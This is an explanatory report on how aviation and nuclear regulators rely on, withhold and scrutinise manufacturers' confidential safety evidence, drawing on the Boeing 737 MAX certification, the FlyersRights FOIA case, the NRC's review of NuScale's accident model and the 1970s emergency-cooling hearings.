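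The FAA also relies on manufacturers because there is so much certification work. About a decade ago, AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* reported a figure from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that manufacturers' staff did more than 90% of it. To take over all of that work, the FAA would have needed to do roughly ten times as much itself. The percentage covers both routine and difficult tasks, so it does not show who made the most important judgements. The share has probably fallen since then. JDA Solutions, which complains of the delays, says that since the MAX crashes the FAA has delegated fewer findings and signed off on more itself for most of the industry.

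Delegation can also improve oversight if the FAA makes good use of the time saved. When the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some certificates for finished aircraft, it said the change would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends. An inspector on the factory floor may learn more about production quality than one who signs certificates.

Finally, defenders of delegation cite the safety record. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person, although manufacturers' staff did much of the certification work for those aircraft. Flying can therefore be very safe with extensive delegation, but it is unclear how much delegation contributed, because pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also keep passengers safe. The record also excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad to an aircraft the FAA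 had certified.

Critics had evidence before those crashes. AVweb reported that Boeing had paid fines for falsifying certification paperwork, and that accident investigators had faulted the FAA's guidance and oversight after the certification of the Boeing 787's battery left out a critical safety test. The legal right to inspect was of little use there, because nobody acting for the FAA had made sure Boeing ran the test.

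### Trade secrets and the Flyers Rights ruling

The FAA may see a manufacturer's proprietary design and test data, but its internal order on type certification forbids staff to release them without the manufacturer's written permission. The public can read the rules and learn that the FAA has issued a certificate, but usually cannot read the evidence that the design meets those rules.

FlyersRights, a passengers' group, challenged this secrecy after the FAA grounded the 737 MAX over the two crashes. While Boeing was fixing the aircraft, the group asked for the documents the FAA was using to decide whether to let it fly again, including flight-test results and safety analyses. In *FlyersRights.org Files Boeing 737 MAX Freedom of Information Act Lawsuit Reply Brief* (2023), the group's president, Paul Hudson, complained that independent experts still could not judge the aircraft for themselves.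 Six aviation safety experts supported the group in court, asking to review the evidence rather than repeat the tests.

The FAA found more than 100 relevant documents and withheld or redacted most of them. It relied on the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information from outside the government. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the decision in June 2023 in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration*, where Judge Tatel rejected four arguments for disclosure.

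FlyersRights argued that Boeing and the FAA had given up confidentiality by promising openness. Boeing's chief executive had spoken of "the most open book the world has ever seen on this subject". The court held that general promises of transparency were not an explicit commitment to release these documents.

The group also asked for the FAA's own comments on Boeing's submissions, but the court allowed the agency to withhold comments that would reveal Boeing's information. Withholding them makes outside review especially difficult, because the FAA's questions and doubts would have shown how carefully it checked Boeing's work.

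FlyersRights also argued that Boeing's methods for showing compliance had become part of the law, which an agency may not keep secret. The court disagreed because Boeing had developed the methods for the 737 MAX alone and the FAA did not have to accept them for any other aircraft. An outsider can therefore know which rule the aircraft had to meet without knowing what the FAA accepted as proof.

The last argument was that the FAA could have released more by removing only the sensitive passages. The court accepted the agency's evidence that this would have left only meaningless fragments. Boeing had objected to releasing even tables of contents, saying they gave competitors a "roadmap" to its methods.

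The court ruled only on access to documents, not on whether the evidence justified returning the aircraft to service. When someone challenges a regulator's decision itself, judges review the docket, which is the official record on which the decision must rest. Parts of it may be confidential. FlyersRights had more success with such a challenge in the D.C. Circuit's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2017). The FAA had refused to regulate the size of airline seats, relying partly on evacuation tests it had not disclosed, and the court told it to reconsider.

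In the 2023 case, the FAA did not dispute that a company loses its claim to confidentiality if it submits information after the government has explicitly said it will disclose that information. This suggests that a regulator that wants outside experts to see safety evidence should say exactly what it will publish before the company submits anything.

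## What the Boeing 737 MAX showed about evidence the regulator did not see

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 without seeing some of Boeing's evidence that a new flight-control system could be dangerous. The system, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. False sensor readings caused it to do so repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

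Several official inquiries then reconstructed what Boeing knew and what it told the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reported the findings of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, who had spent two weeks reading compliance documents held by Boeing. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, so its judgements of motive need some care, but it quotes Boeing's internal documents at length. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) compiled a timeline of the certification and followed it with an audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*.

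### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres this tended to pitch the nose up. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

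Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds and unusual manoeuvres, and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. If MCAS activated by mistake, Boeing expected the pilots to correct it within four seconds, taking one second to recognise the problem and three to react. Under that assumption, Boeing gave the system a less critical safety rating and avoided more complex assessments, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

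The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the four-second response time to FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. It found no studies to support the guidance. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer response times, even for events the pilots expected.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". An internal Boeing document recorded this from July 2015, alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The House committee found that Boeing repeated the information in six updates by 2018 but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. One slow response could not show how often airline pilots would react slowly, but it was a strong reason to test more of them, since the design's safety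 depended on how quickly they reacted.

### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

In March 2016, after test flights showed that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. It also raised the limit on stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

This made the pilots' reaction time more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate the stabiliser would reach the old limit in about two seconds, before Boeing expected the pilot to act, but would take more than nine seconds to reach the new one. A pilot who responded after four seconds would face a movement of about 1.1 degrees, and one who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5. MCAS could then activate again, as it did more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

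Boeing did not update the system safety assessment when it added low-speed values to the software requirements in Revision D. The assessment covered Revision C, which applied only to high speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had decided that the extension needed no new assessment because high speed was the critical case. It also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balance each time.

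The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. The Inspector General did find a revised hazard assessment from 2016, which warned that a reaction time above ten seconds would be catastrophic. Boeing did not submit that assessment to the FAA, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS in original 737*.

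Boeing also did not share its analysis of what would happen if several parts failed together, although EASA, the European aviation regulator, had recommended during its own review of the MAX that Boeing submit it. The worst case Boeing considered for the angle-of-attack sensors was the loss of one while the other gave false readings. Boeing already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore never examined what MCAS could do if a single sensor gave false readings.

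Some Boeing staff saw the danger. In December 2015, an engineer authorised to do certification work for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which later happened on both fatal flights.

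### What the FAA knew, and when

Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They agreed to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also adjusted the stabiliser. One of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan.

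Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a letter to the House committee in September 2020, it said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system by name and had called it "new". The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed MCAS, but criticised how it had done so. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of the system, but that Boeing had given fragments of information to disconnected groups. Many of the documents were revisions of papers for the previous 737, so no single one described MCAS in full. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, without the detailed assumptions behind it, and received it too late to influence the design.

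On 30 March 2016, the leaders of the MAX programme approved the more powerful MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The House committee could not establish whether he knew about the redesign. The FAA official who agreed to the request believed MCAS still worked as originally designed. Indonesia's accident investigators later found that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for the speed trim system.

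Even within the FAA, flight-test staff knew Boeing had strengthened MCAS, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). One of those engineers reviewed the safety assessment and recommended letting Boeing approve it.

The FAA originally planned to approve the two main MCAS assessments itself. In December 2016, it accepted the first and delegated approval to Boeing. In January 2017, it rejected the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated final approval of the corrected version. Across the project, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans in late 2013, and all 91 by March 2017.

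The FAA first did its own detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash. Several of its engineers told the Inspector General that they had never before seen a full account of how the system worked.

### What repeating Boeing's tests would have caught

To discover that the safety assessment was out of date, the FAA needed to know about every change Boeing had made since the assessment. Rerunning the submitted analysis would have given the same answer, because the FAA would have analysed the same old version of the software. A conformity check would not have helped either, because the analysis was out of date, not the aircraft.

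Only clearer disclosure could have fixed the fragmented submissions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document for settling a certification question. It thought the issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose. The FAA and Boeing had 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS.

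The mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond was the error that repeated testing was most likely to catch. In an invented example where one pilot in ten would take longer than ten seconds to respond, a simulator trial with five pilots would have a 41% chance of including at least one such pilot, and a trial with 20 would have an 88% chance. A single session with one pilot is therefore a poor basis for a design.

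The choice of pilots matters as much as their number. Neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA's evaluation pilots were representative of airline crews, so repeating the session with either group might have given the same optimistic result. Boeing's engineering simulator also did not reproduce the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel, which pilots use to move the stabiliser by hand. A second team using that simulator would have got the same false impression of how easily a crew could recover.

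One certification test had a similar weakness. To check how the MAX handled with its stabiliser out of position, Boeing assumed three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees. MCAS could move the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 0.8 degrees in three seconds. Anyone repeating the test as Boeing specified it would also have used 0.6 degrees.

A careful reviewer could have questioned some of Boeing's work without running any new tests. Boeing rated one MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. To meet this target, the company multiplied that probability by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres, which allowed the system itself to fail 1,000 times as often. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure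 was meant for choosing flight tests and that using it this way was not standard practice.

Pressure on delegated staff is harder to detect from test results. In a survey the Inspector General reported in 2015, during the MAX certification, many Boeing engineers doing the FAA's work said they felt undue pressure from managers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of such pressure on the MAX. Engineers with a concern had to try to resolve it inside Boeing's unit before involving the FAA's experts. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) reports that in some cases the same engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA. Repeating the tests independently would have meant relying less on these engineers' judgement, but it would not have revealed the doubts they had not reported to the FAA.

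Even a repeated test can be unreliable if the manufacturer influences it. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported in December 2020 that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. If so, Boeing interfered with a new test of the assumption about pilot reactions that had already failed.

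### Whether delegation was to blame

Most aviation authorities delegate work to industry, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that with adequate oversight "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". The decision about the pilots' manual supports this view. The FAA made that decision directly and still got it wrong, because its official had outdated information. Even if the agency had kept every certification task, its engineers would have been reading the same incomplete documents.

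The Republican leaders of the House committee and its aviation subcommittee emphasised that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed to be re-examined, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*. The Inspector General's audit agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process. That is a weak defence of the process, because the process allowed the FAA to certify MCAS without understanding it.

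The lack of disclosure was the more basic failure, but extensive delegation made the missing information harder to notice by removing some of the people who might have discovered it. The Boeing unit doing the delegated work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. An FAA engineer who had to approve the MCAS assessment personally would have had more reason to ask what had changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

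### What Congress and regulators changed

The 737 MAX was grounded in the United States until November 2020. In its review of Boeing's fixes, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands among the safety issues to resolve. The redesigned software compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading. The FAA also appointed an outside team of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

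In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew and any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic. Had the law been in force earlier, Boeing would have had to describe MCAS in detail and would have found it much harder to justify withholding the ten-second result. Because the duty to disclose is continuing, the law also addresses the problem of assessments going out of date.

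The Act also tries to protect delegated staff. The FAA must approve the people airliner manufacturers appoint to their units, and supervisors may not interfere with their work. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the law allows larger civil penalties for undue pressure. Boeing had just settled two cases of alleged pressure or interference for $1.21 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

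The Department of Transportation's Inspector General made 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit and lists two as still open. One of these is to update the rule for modified versions of existing aircraft. Reviews under that rule focus on the parts a manufacturer changes and anything those changes affect. The MAX's angle-of-attack sensors were unchanged from the previous model, so the process did not require them to be reviewed again, even though new software depended on them.

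Foreign regulators became less willing to rely on the FAA's conclusions. EASA reviewed the MAX's design itself, and its test pilots flew the aircraft in September 2020. Canada's regulator also made its own test flights. When EASA approved the MAX in January 2021, it set some conditions that the FAA had not. For example, it let crews switch off a false stall warning that shakes the control column, which could distract them in an emergency. EASA's work was a valuable check because its pilots and engineers did not answer to Boeing or the FAA, although Boeing supplied the aircraft and much of the data.

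The Act also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and its delegated unit. The panel reported in February 2024, a few weeks after the cover over an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against unit members, particularly through decisions about pay and temporary layoffs.

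Boeing has kept most of its delegated role. The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAXs in 2019 and all new 787s in 2022. In September 2025, it began alternating weeks with Boeing's unit. Boeing's current authorisation runs into 2028.

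## How nuclear regulators accept confidential test data

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), like the FAA, relies on tests that companies run themselves and on evidence the public often cannot read. The NRC bases its licensing decisions largely on its staff's review of what the company provides. It can withhold that material from the public, but the company must formally submit for the docket anything the staff rely on for a safety finding.

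NuScale Power, which sells small reactors, followed the NRC's procedures when it submitted its method for analysing a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and cooling water escapes. Because nobody can test this by breaking pipes in a working reactor, NuScale used a computer program called NRELAP5 to calculate what would happen, and compared the program's predictions with the results of smaller experiments. The NRC had to decide whether those comparisons were good enough.

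### Submitting a report and claiming confidentiality

NuScale described its method in a topical report, a document on one safety subject. Once the NRC approves the report, licence applicants can cite it instead of making the same case again. The NRC's *Topical Report Process* (2022) allows up to about two years for a complex review, and the vendor normally pays the full cost.

A vendor that wants to keep parts of its report secret submits a confidential version, a public version with blanks, and an affidavit, which is a sworn statement explaining why the NRC should withhold the missing parts. The eCFR's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, section 2.390 of the NRC's regulations, requires a senior manager with specific authority to sign the affidavit. In it, the vendor must show where each passage it wants withheld appears and state the harm that publication would cause.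 The vendor must also address whether it has kept the information secret and whether the information is available in public sources.

The NRC then decides whether the material is a trade secret or confidential business information. If it is, the agency weighs the company's competitive position against the public's right to know the basis for its regulatory decision. The NRC can therefore publish a trade secret without the company's permission, which the FAA cannot do. The NRC's *Topical Report Submittal Procedure* also tells vendors to put as much as possible in the public version. Staff can reject a request to withhold a whole page when only a few numbers are sensitive.

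NuScale first submitted its report in December 2016. Its director of regulatory affairs signed the affidavit for a 2019 revision and a covering letter, Rad (2019), *NuScale Power, LLC Submittal of "Loss-of-Coolant Accident Evaluation Model"*. The public version's table of contents names the experiments NuScale used, which is more than Boeing would release, but 20 of the 22 headings are blank in the part that evaluates the program's individual physical models.

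In January 2023, NuScale submitted Revision 3, for a new design that produces 250 megawatts of heat instead of 160. Two months later, the NRC agreed to withhold everything the company had marked. The decision form, attached to Vivanco (2023), *Proprietary Determination for NuScale Topical Report*, cites "the statements in the affidavit" as the basis and does not explain how staff weighed the public interest.

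The NRC may withhold too much when it relies on the company's affidavit. The NRC's redacted evaluation of Revision 3 omits the scale of NuScale's main test facility. A NuScale paper, *Analysis of blowdown event in small modular natural circulation integral test facility*, had already given the scale as one-third of the reactor's length and 1/253 of its volume, although the company has since modified the facility. The NRC can reconsider a decision to withhold information, for example after a Freedom of Information Act request.

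### Questions, audits and the docket

In July 2023, the NRC found Revision 3 complete enough to review. In such reviews, staff begin drafting their safety evaluation early and leave what they call "holes" where they lack information. They base their formal questions to the vendor on these holes, so each question concerns information they need to make a finding.

The vendor must repeat each question word for word in its answer, and must provide both a public and a confidential version. Outsiders can therefore read many of the regulator's doubts, but not always the vendor's answers. In the FlyersRights case, the FAA was able to withhold such doubts. In one public response, NuScale Power explains that its model starts emergency cooling when steam fills more than 90% of a particular region of the reactor. A long passage is then blanked out before the response concludes that the exact trigger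 point either makes little difference or matters only in accidents that are not the worst ones.

Staff can also audit a vendor's files, which means reading them without taking them away. The NRC's *Regulatory Audits* (2019), known as LIC-111, encourages staff to use audits to understand an application, verify information and identify what the company still needs to submit. Auditors can read detailed calculations and question the engineers who made them. They usually work at the company's offices or through an online portal that blocks copying and downloading. If they need time to work with a computer code or data file, they must do so at the audit site or ask the company to submit it.

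These restrictions encourage companies to open their files, because the Freedom of Information Act applies to any document in an NRC employee's possession. The Act does not cover files that stay with the vendor, but those files are also missing from the record if a judge or another reviewer later wants to check the decision.

LIC-111 requires the company to submit, for the docket, any information that staff rely on for a finding. Staff cannot base a licensing decision solely on an audit. If an auditor finds a calculation that the decision depends on, the NRC must formally request it. The company can mark the document confidential, but under section 2.390 the company cannot withdraw it once it forms part of the basis for an official decision.

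Staff normally publish a plan before the audit. Within 90 days of finishing the audit, or before the decision if that comes sooner, they must place a summary on the docket. The summary lists the documents they read in enough detail for someone to retrieve the same revisions from the company.

Information that helps staff understand an application is hard to separate in practice from information they rely on. NuScale's report summarised how well its program matched each experiment, and NRC staff audited some of the calculations behind those summaries. The summaries are on the docket, but the full calculations may exist only in NuScale's files. A later reader who doubted one of the matches could learn that NRC staff had checked it, but could not follow the calculation.

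### Conditions on how the company produces its evidence

Because staff do not repeat every test, the NRC also regulates how companies produce and report their evidence. Section 50.9 of its regulations requires licence applicants and licensees to provide information that is "complete and accurate in all material respects". Section 52.6 sets a similar rule for companies seeking approval of a design alone.

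Section 50.9 also requires applicants and licensees to notify the NRC, generally within two working days, of information they have identified as having a significant implication for public safety. A reactor applicant with a result like the Boeing test pilot's slow reaction would have to report it, but only after recognising its importance.

Appendix B to Part 50 sets 18 criteria for quality assurance. Companies must follow written test procedures with acceptance limits and calibrate their instruments. Someone other than the original designer must verify the design, although a colleague may do it. Quality staff need enough independence from cost and schedule to pursue problems. Records must be retrievable and identify who recorded the data, so an auditor who doubts a temperature reading can trace it to a person and an instrument. These checks offer less protection if a company falsifies its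 records.

Research laboratories are not automatically exempt from quality assurance assessments. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* lists a June 2024 notice on the assessments that companies must make of US Department of Energy laboratories.

Section 50.43(e) adds a requirement for designs that differ significantly from reactors licensed before 1997 or that use innovative safety features. NuScale's reactor is one of these, because its cooling water circulates without pumps as hot water rises. The company must demonstrate each safety feature through analysis, tests, experience or a combination, and show that the features work acceptably together. It must also have enough data to check its analytical tools, such as computer programs, across normal operation and accidents. Alternatively, it can test a prototype plant.

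Some of these rules may change. Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300* describes a presidential order to reform the NRC, with deadlines at nine and eighteen months. The NRC's proposals since then include new definitions of the events that safety analyses must cover.

### Checking a computer program against experiments

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203 describes how to qualify a computer program for accident analysis. The agency issued it with matching guidance for its own reviewers, according to the Federal Register (2006), so applicants and reviewers know in advance what the evidence should contain.

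NuScale Power's *NuScale Topical Report Loss-of-Coolant Accident Evaluation Model* (2020) applies the four-part procedure to the company's reactor. The vendor first decides what the program must predict, such as the water level above the fuel, and ranks the physical processes that affect it. It then assembles experiments that cover the important processes. Some isolate one process, such as steam rising through water, while others use a scale model to study how processes interact. Next, the vendor builds its model of the reactor. Finally, it compares predictions with measurements and judges whether the program is adequate for the full-size plant.

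*Safety Evaluation Report by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a January 2025 draft that still needed full management and legal review, describes how NRC staff judged NuScale's comparisons. NuScale used 11 sets of older experiments run by other organisations, some of them paid for by the NRC. None had followed NuScale's quality programme. NuScale qualified ten of the sets using guidance from an industry standard and relied on published results for the other. Staff accepted all 11 because the NRC had already reviewed the data for similar programs.

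The program did not match every experiment closely, as these three comparisons show.

| Experiment | Where the program went wrong | Why staff accepted the result |
|---|---|---|
| FLECHT-SEASET, water boiling away from heated rods | Steam appeared too early and too much water left the test section | The reactor keeps a large depth of water above its core |
| Semiscale, water circulating without pumps | Flow was up to 40% too high when the system had lost some of its water | The program predicted natural circulation well overall |
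| Wilson, bubbles rising through water | Steam content was generally too high, usually by no more than 25% | Staff found the error acceptable without giving a detailed reason |

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Predicting that water boils away faster than it does is cautious, but predicting too much flow can make cooling look better than it is. Staff could tolerate errors because NuScale's calculations predicted a large depth of water above the fuel. But that depth came from the same program, so the argument works only if the program's errors are small compared with the depth.

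The rules also require cautious assumptions. For this kind of analysis, NuScale had to assume that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard curve predicts. Such assumptions help protect the public from errors that neither the vendor nor the regulator has found.

NuScale also built a scale model of its reactor at Oregon State University, because the design is so different from other reactors. A scale model distorts some of the physics. A simple cylinder built at the published scale would have about nine times as much wall per litre of water as the full-size version, so heat passing into the walls would matter more. NRC staff therefore used the facility to check whether the program could predict important processes, rather than as a direct test of the reactor's safety.

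### Two problems the reviewers found

One of the NRC's main concerns was a formula that predicts when steam will blanket a fuel rod and stop water from cooling it properly. NuScale based the formula on tests at a facility in Karlstein, Germany. NuScale divided the data into three groups, fitted the formula to two of them and tested it on the third, then repeated this until it had tested the formula on each group. The three safety limits it calculated were within 0.01 of each other.

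NuScale then chose a slightly higher limit of 1.15, so the heat needed to blanket the rod had to be at least 15% more than the heat the rod was giving off. The limit is meant to give 95% confidence that a rod at the limit has at least a 95% chance of not being blanketed. The draft's conditions set a limit of 1.20 for certain analyses, but the public version leaves out which ones.

The statistics could not show whether the Karlstein tests, which used steady conditions, resembled an accident in which a valve opens by mistake and the reactor's pressure falls quickly. An earlier NRC review of another program had found "mixed results" when people applied steady tests to such rapid changes. Some formulas predicted the timing well, but others missed the problem altogether. After NuScale sent more information, NRC staff concluded that its predictions would be accurate or cautious. The public version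 includes the concern and the conclusion, but the technical argument connecting them is blanked out.

The second problem was in a method the NRC had approved in 2020. NuScale had adjusted an older formula for predicting the same loss of cooling, and its report gave the adjustment as both an equation and a graph. During the new review, staff noticed that the two did not match. The equation generally gave values more than 10% higher, which would make the fuel look safer. Staff could not tell from their earlier evaluation which version they had approved. NuScale supplied plots comparing the equation's predictions with Karlstein data, and staff decided that the equation was the approved version.

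Staff found this error by rereading the documents, without repeating any test. But the first review had missed it, and the NRC relied on more evidence from NuScale to resolve it.

### The limits of an approval

The NRC approves a method only for stated uses. Its evaluation lists limitations, which define where the method applies, and conditions, which specify what else later applicants must provide. The draft evaluation for NuScale contains 13 limitations and conditions. They restrict the method to the 250-megawatt design and to version 1.7 of NRELAP5, unless NuScale makes changes through a process the NRC has approved.

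NuScale can also use the method only for accidents in which water stays above the fuel. It left out models of overheated and damaged fuel because its calculations never predicted that the water would fall below that level. If a later calculation predicts that it would, the company cannot use the method for that accident and must submit a revised one.

The draft also withholds approval for several assumptions, including that plant operators will act to improve the outcome during the first 72 hours. An applicant who relies on such actions must describe them and get separate approval. A similar condition would have drawn more attention to Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react.

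The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts set up by law, can also review a topical report before staff finish their evaluation. An NRC meeting transcript shows separate sessions for NuScale and the staff to discuss this report, followed by time for public comment.

After the final evaluation, the vendor issues an approved version of the report with "A" added to its number, and staff check that nothing in it changes their conclusions. The NRC's *Staff – A Verification Form 896 for NuScale Topical Report* (2025) records this check for Revision 5, released on 30 May 2025.

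### What opponents can see in a licensing hearing

A topical report does not get its own hearing, but opponents can challenge its evidence when a company applies for a licence that relies on it. People whose interests the licence could affect, such as neighbours of the proposed plant, can ask for a hearing before a licensing board. They must identify a specific dispute with the application and support it, which is difficult if the relevant pages are blank. NRC hearing notices have therefore commonly given potential opponents ten days to request confidential material, if they are likely to qualify for a hearing and can show that they need the material.

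Section 2.390 lets the NRC give parties access to trade secrets under a protective order, which restricts who may read the material and how they may use it. The board can discuss it in closed sessions. If the NRC later decides the information should be public, it must also release the transcript of those sessions. The agency can also show confidential material to its contractors and other government officials under a protective agreement.

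With this access, an opponent's expert could read NuScale's missing argument about rapid pressure changes and tell the board if it was wrong. The experts who supported FlyersRights had no such access. Under the Freedom of Information Act, releasing a document to one requester generally means releasing it to everyone. A protective order lets a regulator give evidence to a company's critics without giving it to the company's competitors.

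Protective orders let only a limited group of people see confidential test data. Opponents must qualify for a hearing and find experts they can afford, and they cannot publish the confidential details of what they learn. An engineer or insurer with no role in the case sees only the public version. Even the parties usually cannot repeat the tests, because the order gives them access to documents but not to a test facility.

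The timing of a challenge also depends on how the NRC approved the design. The NRC certified NuScale's 160-megawatt design by regulation, which settles most safety questions for later licence hearings. NRC staff approved the 250-megawatt design in May 2025, but their approval does not bind a licensing board, so opponents would have more opportunity to contest the evidence.

### Britain's Generic Design Assessment

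Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation examines reactor designs through a voluntary process called Generic Design Assessment, working with the environmental regulators. As in the United States, the vendor supplies most of the evidence and can keep commercial secrets out of the published version. But British rules set fewer detailed design requirements than American rules do. The vendor has to argue that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and the regulator judges the whole argument.

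The vendor publishes a redacted safety case and invites public comments throughout the assessment. The regulators publish their assessment reports, their more serious technical concerns, and the vendor's plans for resolving those concerns. A successful vendor receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation, but whoever builds the plant still needs a site licence.

In American licensing hearings, opponents can read confidential data under a protective order and question it before a board. The British assessment has no equivalent. Members of the public can submit comments and request missing material under information laws, but they otherwise depend on the regulators to examine the confidential evidence.

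## When nuclear safety tests were repeated by someone else

American nuclear regulators have sometimes decided that reviewing a vendor's evidence was not enough and paid for their own tests. They began doing this on a large scale after government experiments in Idaho gave an alarming result in late 1970.

### Emergency water that missed the core

In a loss-of-coolant accident, an emergency system has to refill the reactor within about a minute, or the fuel may melt from the heat it still gives off after shutdown. By the late 1960s, vendors were building reactors so large that a melted core might break through the containment building around the reactor. Public safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency system, which engineers had designed almost entirely from simplified computer calculations.

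The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, checked those calculations in small experiments called Semiscale. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Researchers heated it electrically, let the water escape through a simulated break and injected emergency water. According to the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation, steam pressure kept this water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break.

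The result showed that the computer programs could be badly wrong, and similar programs supplied most of the evidence that real emergency systems would work. It did not show that those systems would fail, because the model differed from a power reactor in layout as well as size. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it published interim criteria for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

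### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the criteria. Its members had no test facility, so they studied the AEC's own reports. The AEC assumed in its calculations that fuel rods would keep their shape during an accident. But in tests at Oak Ridge, a government laboratory, rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted peak, and swollen rods can block the channels that carry cooling water. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019) reports that the AEC cancelled funding for those tests the month it issued the criteria. Someone sympathetic to the challengers wrote this account soon after the hearings, and it went online much later.

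The AEC opened national hearings in January 1972. It refused to let its opponents subpoena documents or witnesses, but released many internal memos when they threatened to sue. One memo came from Morris Rosen, who led the AEC branch that assessed such systems, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, who later called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". They wrote it weeks before the AEC issued the criteria, and warned that the calculations were too uncertain to be a clear basis for licensing.

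Other government staff then testified. Norman Lauben, who had served on the task force that developed the criteria, said that lowering one variable by 20% could turn an acceptable emergency system into one that might not prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said the measurement uncertainty was at least 20%. An Oak Ridge metallurgist read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts. The manager of the Idaho safety programme said the AEC had made his laboratory remove almost all discussion of what the Semiscale tests meant for real reactors. He later lost that job, though officials denied that his testimony was the reason.

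The hearings reviewed the evidence without repeating the tests, but the review was powerful because challengers could question the people who had produced the evidence. Boeing's engineers had similar doubts about the 737 MAX, but nobody outside the company questioned them until after the crashes. Still, questioning alone could not establish whether emergency cooling would work in a large reactor. In autumn 1972, with the hearings still under way, the AEC told local licensing boards to set the issue aside and proceed with 17 new plants.

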